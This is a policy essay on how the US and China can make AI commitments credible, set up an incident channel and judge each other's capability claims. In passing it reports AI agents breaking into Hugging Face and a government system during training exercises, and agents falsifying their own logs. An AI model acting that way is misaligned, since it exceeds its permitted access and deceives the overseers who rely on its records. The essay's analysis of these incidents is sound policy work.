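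The size of the deposit is harder to settle. A government is unlikely to hand over so many chips that losing them would outweigh gaining world dominance, and a fixed number will matter less as it builds more. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing something that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

The second mechanism is a weapon that works only in response to an attack, which the engineer Eric Drexler called an active shield. A rival would have to be sure that the restriction was real and that the United States did not have enough ordinary weapons to attack without the shields. The owner might also fake an attack to unlock the weapon, or the rival might hide a real attack to keep it locked. A weapon that shuts down when it enters a certain country's airspace would be easier to design because it only needs to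 detect its own location.

A third way to make the promise believable is an automatic penalty. For example, a switch could cut the power to important American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The United States might still build new systems that the switch did not control. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Being able to override a penalty in this way protects against false alarms, but a dominant state might use the override to escape punishment. If the switch had no override, a rival could cripple the United States by forging evidence of an American attack.

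### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make believable if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it, though it might be possible with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. They are more optimistic about the case they consider realistic, in which the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it against the rival.

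An example shows how much these doubts help. Suppose again that the rival will attack if it puts the chance of being dominated above 30%. If it considers each of the three conditions 80% likely, given the ones before it, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, and it attacks. If measures like those above lower only its estimate of American aggression, from 80% to 40%, the overall chance falls to 26% and it no longer attacks, even though it still largely distrusts the United States. It may need even less reassurance if it expects to catch up within a few years.

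Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, by reducing the risk of a war that would be extremely damaging even if it won. Some Americans may still object that reassuring an adversary concedes too much, because it gives up options the United States worked hard to gain. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the ability to win a nuclear war.

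This is a good answer if the risk of such a war is substantial, but the experts Patell and Guest cite disagree widely about how likely it is. The answer also works better for some measures than for others. A president gives up little by promising not to destroy another country, but would take a real military risk by relying on weapons that an enemy could trick into staying locked. They also leave open how to stop rivals from pressuring America into other, less reasonable promises once it can bind itself.

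### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A military that used AI to interpret radar warnings but left the launch decision to a person would comply with the narrower version but might breach the broader one.

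Neither government has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, so each loses little by keeping its promise not to. The promise is therefore easy to believe, but it is weak evidence of how either side will behave when restraint would put it at a disadvantage. Both sides could have more to gain from breaking the promise if AI-guided attacks became so fast that leaders feared they would have no time to respond.

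A government that secretly broke its promise would probably face no penalty at first, because the evidence would be in some of the most closely guarded software in the world. Only insiders, spies or accident investigators would be likely to notice. If the other side found out, it might automate its own forces, which is a more serious penalty than a damaged reputation, but fear of this response deters a government only if it expects to be caught.

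### Anthropic's pause pledge

A company has already weakened a promise to limit its AI under pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that no longer implied such a pause.

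Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. The original clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A later version let it do so if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the more demanding ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry.

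In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives more detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next important thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect those models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it about as severely.

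The promise was easy to keep while the thresholds were far away. As they came closer, keeping it risked Anthropic's place among the leading developers, and Anthropic withdrew it. This is much like the power shift problem, except that the promise became harder to keep, whereas in Patell and Guest's model the gain from breaking it grows. Karnofsky says his main motive was to correct design flaws. He argues that a pause by one company might not make the world safer, and that a rigid promise can force a company to do the wrong thing when circumstances change. He may be right, but a rival that had relied on the promise would still have lost the protection it offered.

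Anthropic lost trust by making the change. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider its commitments broken, and that some now regard all such promises by AI laboratories as worthless. The financial damage is harder to see. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that seven months later a leaked prospectus for the company's stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. If a loss of trust was the main penalty, it was too small to make the company keep its pledge.

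Everyone could see this change because Anthropic announced it. A quiet breach, such as a decision to classify a dangerous model as safe, would have been harder for outsiders to detect. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy encouraged such decisions, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a pause. Anthropic now publishes a report on its risks every three to six months, but it still largely judges itself. The policy requires outside review only in special cases, although in April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review.

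A government writing its own promise should therefore state prominently when the promise lapses, so that the rival does not discover an escape clause later. It could also make the promise conditional on the rival's conduct, which would make it easier to keep. Anthropic's new policy similarly commits the company to try to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at similar cost.

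### The White House accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September 2026. The companies promised four layers of oversight, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes:

1. Controls during training and use that track risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
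2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor that checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. A company that broke it would mainly risk embarrassment. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already looking into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies, might investigate one that falsely claimed to comply. A conspicuous failure could also lead to regulation, since the accord mentions possible future laws. But the whole industry would share the burden of regulation, so the company responsible would bear only part of it.

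Outsiders can check some of the promises more easily than others. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by the end of 2026, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. They also promised to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. Outsiders could notice a missed deadline fairly easily, but a weak audit would be harder to notice because the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor's report goes to the company's own board committee.

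Some important companies made no promise. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord leaves out what matters most to China, a promise by the American government not to use the companies' models for deliberate attacks. The companies promised to keep their models from breaking into systems unintentionally. If they publish convincing audits, Beijing may become more confident that they can control their AI, but it would still need a separate promise from Washington about how the American government will use it.

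### Binding a successor

Even a sincere government cannot guarantee what the next one will do. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that after the 2024 agreement he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue with China, but that it did not seem particularly interested. The new administration could let the talks lapse without renouncing the agreement. The interruption was temporary, because the administration changed its mind in 2026, but China could not have known that when Biden left office.

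A law would bind a new president more firmly than a statement by the old one, although a later Congress could repeal it. A deposit abroad would give the new government something to lose even if it cared nothing for its predecessor's reputation. Both sides would have to arrange the deposit before the expected breakthrough, while the sender still needed the rival's trust.

A government can also make its promise for a shorter period. If there is a 5% chance each year of a lasting turn to aggression, the risk over four years is about 19%, well below the 30% at which the rival in the example would attack. The government could offer a four-year promise and renew it before it expired, and the rival could use that time to strengthen its defences or catch up.

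## Warning a rival during an AI incident

A government that has kept all its promises about AI may still have to explain why AI agents from its country broke into a rival's computers. If nobody ordered the intrusion, the government has to admit that it, or one of its companies, lost control of the agents, but a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that major powers distrust each other so deeply that they could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

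### When a denial is worth believing

Once the victim has found the intruders, saying "we did not order this" is weak evidence of innocence, because an attacker could say the same. A warning that says this is more convincing if it comes before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker would usually want to keep its access secret.

Suppose that a government loses 10 units in embarrassment and disclosed secrets if it warns the victim. If it stays silent and the victim finds the intrusion, it loses 40 to retaliation. A government that lost control by accident should then warn the victim if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. An attacker also loses its secret access, worth, say, 50 units, if it warns the victim or is discovered. It would lose 60 by warning and 90 if it stayed silent and was discovered, so it should warn only if the chance of discovery is above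 60 ÷ 90, or 67%. Between 25% and 67%, only a government that lost control by accident would send a warning, so the victim can believe it.

The example implies that a victim that is bad at detecting intrusions will receive few honest warnings, since even an innocent government may stay silent and hope the intrusion goes unnoticed. It also implies that a warning does little to rule out an attacker that has already copied what it wanted. Such an attacker no longer needs the access, so its threshold drops to the same 25%.

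### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

A government also cannot warn anyone about an intrusion it has not noticed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended.

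Suppose again that the victim had been a Chinese ministry, and that it announced the intrusion on the same day Hugging Face did. On 17 July, American officials could truthfully have denied knowing anything about it, but three days later they would have had to add that the agents were American. It would have been more careful to say at first that they had found no government operation and were asking American AI developers to check their systems.

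Chinese investigators would have had good reason to suspect that a state was behind the attack. METR, which investigated it independently, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined in the attack. It concluded that they seemed motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the program scoring their exercise worked. An analyst in Beijing would probably not have thought of this explanation, and might not have believed it if an American official had offered it.

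In June 2026, a month before that attack, an OpenAI model reached non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article does not give the dates when OpenAI noticed the access or told the Australian government. The order of events in VOA's account suggests that Australia spoke publicly only after the late-August reports on Hugging Face, which would be at least eight weeks after the access, though the government may have known much sooner.

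Australia is an American ally and could probably ask OpenAI for more details. A rival would notice that "no evidence" of access to patient records does not rule out access, especially if it knew that other OpenAI agents had falsified their logs. It might also wonder what else happened in June that nobody had reported yet.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. One problem was that the Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.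 Another was that Beijing appears to have seen the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas Washington wanted to manage specific risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration, as did the State Department post that had helped run it. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue, after the release of Mythos had made the White House more interested in talking. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without an official dialogue.

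Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first new round of AI talks in September, during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. The summit in Washington followed days later, and the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the American government promised another exchange by November and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese statement was one page and light on detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

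The two governments use different names for the forum. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both countries agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and its spokesman Guo Jiakun was still speaking of AI on 28 September, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The difference may be harmless, since American officials seem to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. But if the software on a patrol drone failed, a Chinese officer might think the channel covered the failure, while an American officer might think it didn't because the drone wasn't superintelligent.

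In his speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents, The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the phrase comes from Trump, who used it in an NBC interview without defining it. The Chinese account of the meeting in Global Times (2026) does not mention guardrails or the incident channel.

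The White House had published no account of the meeting when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reported on it. On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included the understanding that humans must take part in military decisions, although Bessent presented it as a major achievement of the trip. A Chinese official who wanted to hold Washington to any of this would have to rely on remarks reported on American television.

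It is also unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. On 8 October, the Chinese foreign ministry referred a question about its date and participants to an unnamed "competent department", according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 later reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting on the 27th. However, EconoTimes wrote on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date, and neither government is known to have confirmed since then that the session was held.

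### Thresholds, staffing and follow-up

The governments have not publicly defined a serious incident, and the experts who spoke to VOA differ on what would count as one. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally disabling a hospital's computers.

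The choice between Triolo's rule and Chan's would have mattered in summer 2026. Hugging Face is based in New York, so under Triolo's rule Washington would have told Beijing that another American company's agents had attacked it. Under Chan's rule, Washington probably would not have. Neither rule would have covered the Medicare portal incident, because Australia is not a party to the arrangement. But a Chinese official might have learned more from that incident than from the Hugging Face attack, because it involved an American model inside a foreign government's system.

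A low threshold for warnings gives the rival practice in reading them before a dangerous incident occurs, but it also produces many messages about trivial events. To manage this, staff on the two sides could exchange a monthly list of minor incidents and use the urgent channel only for incidents that affected the other country or might still be spreading.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. This distinction is useful afterwards, but in the first hours officials may not know whether an agent malfunctioned or somebody stole the model and gave it orders. The threshold should therefore depend on what happened to the victim, which officials can establish first.

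Nobody has announced who would answer an alert either. Triolo thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel therefore needs people on duty at all hours who can interpret technical logs and have the authority to contact a president immediately. The two countries may also be unsure which line to use, because they agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, and an incident involving a military AI system could fall under both.

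The largest gap is in what happens after an alert. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the countries lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one could still misread a technical event as an attack. They could reduce this risk by agreeing, for instance, that the receiver may disconnect its systems without the sender treating this as preparation for a counter-attack.

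### A model notification

A first message could look like this (the incident is invented):

1. **What happened.** "At 02:10 UTC on 4 March, AI agents operated by a company in our country entered the appointment system of a hospital group in yours. We have found no official who ordered or approved this. The agents were taking part in an exercise that the company believed it had confined to its own network."
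2. **Which system.** "About 40 agents took part. All ran on Model A, in the version completed on 1 October 2026."
3. **What we have stopped.** "The company shut the agents down at 05:30 UTC and disconnected their machines. You should see no traffic from the addresses in the annex after that time. If you do, please tell us and block it."
4. **What we do not know.** "We do not know whether the agents copied patient records or left software behind. They could alter some of the company's logs, so those logs may be wrong."
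5. **What evidence we attach.** "The annex lists addresses and times. It also contains a hash of the company's complete logs, which we are prepared to show to an investigator whom we both accept."
6. **When we will write again.** "You will hear from us by 12:00 UTC today, even if we have learned nothing new. A duty officer is available at the number below until then."

Each part makes the warning more believable but also tells the rival something the sender might prefer to keep to itself:

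| Part | What it does for credibility | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The receiver can compare the times and the target with its own records | An admission of fault, and how well the sender can trace its agents |
| Which system | The sender commits itself to one explanation and cannot easily switch to another | What the model can do |
| What has stopped | The receiver can check this immediately | How quickly the sender detects an intrusion and shuts it down |
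| What is unknown | Later bad news will not make the first message look like a lie | Gaps in the company's monitoring |
| Evidence | The sender cannot rewrite the logs without changing the hash | Details of the company's network and perhaps its other work |
| Next message | The receiver can see within hours whether the sender keeps its word | Little, though the sender may have to write before it is ready |

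The receiver cannot check the sender's claim that no official ordered the intrusion. The sender therefore has to include other statements that the receiver can check, and get all of them right. Giving a wrong shutdown time would do more damage than admitting that the time is uncertain. It is also safer to say "we have found no official who ordered the intrusion" than "no official ordered the intrusion", since a government three hours into an incident has probably not asked every agency.

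The hash proves only that nobody has changed the logs since the message. If the agents had already falsified them, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July, the false logs would still match the hash. The sender should add records that the agents could not reach, such as those of the company's internet provider.

Naming the model may contradict something the sender said earlier. If the sender told the rival that Model A could not break into a hospital network, it should openly withdraw that claim in this message. The sender can leave out how the agents got in, unless the victim needs that information to fix the flaw. In that case, it should send the details separately to the technical staff making the repair, because the same flaw may exist in thousands of other systems.

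### Earlier proposals

The incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their weapons. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed several such measures for military AI. One was an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another was a commitment to human control over nuclear launches, which Biden and Xi largely made in 2024.

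The 1972 agreement contained rules of conduct as well as arrangements for talking. Captains knew which manoeuvres to avoid, so both navies could see when a ship broke the rules. The channel agreed in 2026 has no such rules. If both countries had promised, for example, to test hacking agents only on machines without internet access, a victim would at least know that an escaped agent meant a broken rule, and could ask what the sender had done to enforce it.

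*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker et al., 2023) describes a workshop organised by OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants discussed six measures: crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, documents describing AI systems, labels that show where content came from, joint tests and exercises, and sharing datasets and evaluations. The September agreement covers hotlines and perhaps some of the sharing of incident information. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would be a limited step towards sharing evaluations, since explaining how one tests a model reveals much less than sharing the results.

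Of the measures left out so far, joint exercises would be the most useful to add. A Chinese expert quoted in AI Safety in China considers a sweeping framework unrealistic but recommends joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, talks on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. In an exercise, each side could send the other an invented warning and find out whether anyone answered, whether the translation was right and how the receiver interpreted "we do not know". Neither side would have to reveal anything about a real model. Even this may be ambitious for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results in September may be close to the most the relationship allows.

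### How a channel can be ignored or misused

China and the United States already have a channel for avoiding accidents between their ships and aircraft, under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. They held its annual session in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But in August 2022, China had cancelled meetings under the agreement and suspended climate talks to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers and said China had declined.

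Beijing might treat the AI channel the same way, particularly if it still regards talks on AI as a favour within the wider relationship. The officials in charge also negotiate over tariffs and chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and the trade truce expires in January. Either government could suspend the AI dialogue to make a point about trade. The two sides could reduce this risk by having technical staff run the alert line separately and agreeing to keep it open even if the political talks stop.

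A sender can also abuse the channel while following its procedures. An attacker might report a small intrusion so that the victim looks in the wrong place, or promise more information at noon so that the victim waits until then. A receiver could misuse honest warnings by publishing them as admissions of fault or by studying the annexes for weaknesses. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. If an American company reports an incident and then finds its network addresses in a Chinese newspaper, it will probably report the next one later and in less detail.

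The receiver can limit the harm from a false warning by not delaying its own defence to fit the sender's timetable. This is why the sender in the model notification asks the hospital's government to block suspicious traffic and does not ask it to wait. If a sender asks the victim to leave an agent running, even for a plausible technical reason, it is asking for what an attacker would want most.

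## Judging a rival's capability claim

Most claims about a rival's AI are less urgent than a warning about an intrusion, so the receiver has time to examine them. In June 2026, for example, the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology released a bug-finding tool called Tulongfeng and described it as comparable to Mythos. The Wall Street Journal reported this, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked its article in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*. An official in Washington might have believed the company because the news was alarming, or dismissed it because the company was selling something, but neither reaction has much to do with whether the claim was true.

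The official could instead take six steps:

1. Fix exactly what the speaker claims.
2. Ask who is speaking, and to whom.
3. List what else would be visible if the claim were true.
4. Look for evidence that the speaker does not control.
5. Change the estimate by as much as the evidence justifies.
6. Write down what would change the judgement again.

"Comparable to Mythos" could mean that Tulongfeng can find a flaw when shown the right stretch of code, or that it can search large programs unaided and turn the flaws it finds into working attacks. The second ability would worry Washington far more, but 360 claimed only that its tool was comparable at finding bugs.

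The audience matters because each one gives a speaker a different reason to distort the truth:

| Audience | What the speaker may want | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and customers | Money | Overstates its own strength |
| Voters | Credit for success, or support for more spending | Overstates its own lead, or the rival's |
| Superiors | Promotion, or no blame | Overstates progress and hides failures |
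| Enemies | Deterrence, or less attention | Overstates or understates its own strength |

One statement often reaches several of these audiences. In August 2026 the Beijing developer Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It delayed publishing the model's parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A government could see this as a sensible precaution and a customer could see it as an advertisement. Z.ai also had shareholders to consider, having listed in Hong Kong in January. Its market value had risen from $7 billion to about $65 billion by mid-July, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government. The warning may have been both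 sincere and good for the share price.

For the third step, the official could reason that if Tulongfeng were as good as Mythos, software makers would probably soon receive reports of serious new flaws from 360. Suppose the chance of seeing such reports within three months is 70% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The chance of seeing none is then 30% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, so a lack of reports would be evidence against the claim. It would be almost no evidence if the tool belonged to an intelligence agency, which would keep the flaws it found for its own use.

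### How far to move the estimate

Suppose that before the announcement the official thought there was a 20% chance that 360 had a tool as good as Mythos. Suppose also that a company with such a tool would say so 90% of the time, and that a company without one would make the same claim 60% of the time because it helps sales. Out of 100 such companies, 20 would have the tool and 18 of those would announce it, while 48 of the 80 without it would also claim to have it. Since 18 of the 66 claims would be true, the announcement should raise the official's estimate from 20% to 27%.

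The calculation is quicker with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the announcement, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, which convert back to a probability of 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%.

Now suppose an independent laboratory tests the tool. A tool as good as Mythos would pass 80% of the time and a worse one 10%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds to 3 and the estimate to 75%. A failure has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, which lowers the estimate to 8%.

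| Estimate before the claim | After the claim | If the tool then passes | If the tool then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 39% | 2% |
| 20% | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| 50% | 60% | 92% | 25% |

Two officials who start out 5% and 50% confident in a rival's claim will still disagree after seeing the same successful test. A second, independent pass would bring them to 83% and 99%. Three newspaper reports of one laboratory's result count as only one piece of evidence. An official who starts at 20% and counts the same test twice would end up at 96% instead of 75%.

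All these inputs are guesses, and a different official could defend different ones. The calculation is still useful because it requires the official to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Otherwise, the official might treat a confident announcement as strong support for the claim, even if the company always makes confident announcements.

The official should also write down in advance what would change the estimate, because a disappointing test result is much easier to explain away if nobody has defined one beforehand. A note might read: "I will go below 10% if the tool misses flaws that researchers discovered after its release. I will go above 60% if a laboratory with no ties to 360 reproduces its results. I will look again on 1 October."

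### Testing Chinese models from outside

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the parameters and anyone can run and test the models. This gives a foreign government evidence that the developer cannot control, at least about released models.

CAISI has been collecting such evidence since 2025. That September, it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The model scored 93% on one mathematics test, compared with 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

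The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how far a developer's account can differ from an outsider's. V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, according to DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI (2026) estimated the lag at about eight months. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did worst.

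The gap was much wider on a test whose questions the developer could not have seen. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of software repairs, V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek may have tuned its model for the public tests, or V4 Pro may be bad at the kind of work PortBench requires. A receiver who had seen only the public scores would have thought the two models were close.

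CAISI combines nine benchmarks into one figure by giving each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)), then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's reporting scale, every extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI measures the lag in months by finding an earlier American model with about V4 Pro's ability, in this case GPT-5.

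A single ability score hides how unevenly a model performs across tests. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on a mathematics competition and 34 points behind it on PortBench. A percentage gap therefore means little by itself. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but the gap in CAISI's results could be 3 or 34 points, depending on the test.

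In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3. In one exercise, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another exercise, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into attacks. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

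These results were preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers could run only a selection of tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from the Chrome benchmark alone. On the same benchmark, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint report and 21.4% in CAISI's own July report, which gives some idea of how much scores vary.

### Four months or eight

Estimates of how far China is behind differ by a factor of two, partly because they compare different things:

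| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, cyber only | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight models with the best closed ones, on a broad index | 4 months |

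The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes AISI's tests, which used both short cyber tasks and simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, longer than the four months in The Decoder's headline, so China's open models have caught up somewhat on these tests.

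Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into an index. The four-month average gap it has found since January 2026 corresponds to eight points on that index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But Epoch compares open models with closed ones, whatever their country, so its comparison would miss a closed Chinese model that was better than the open ones and would count an American open model as part of the trailing side. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports a different trend from AISI's, with the gap widening slightly since October 2025.

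The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied fully to Epoch's index, which it may not, four months would become nearly eight. The analysis also describes an error in the other direction. Outsiders often test open models through hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro itself.

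Evaluators have audiences too. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the centre, said that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that the private company Artificial Analysis found a roughly constant gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI found a widening one. This is a reason to check CAISI's work, but a weak reason to ignore it. The centre also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which did not fit Lutnick's message. And since V4 Pro is open-weight, a laboratory in Beijing could repeat the public tests and publish any mistakes it found.

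The figures also go out of date quickly. By late November 2026 the lag had apparently grown again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and mentions that the lag could reach nine months if American restrictions on chips and distillation continue to have an effect. An official still using the spring figure of four months would have been relying on a comparison of models that both countries had since replaced.

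### What the tests cannot reach

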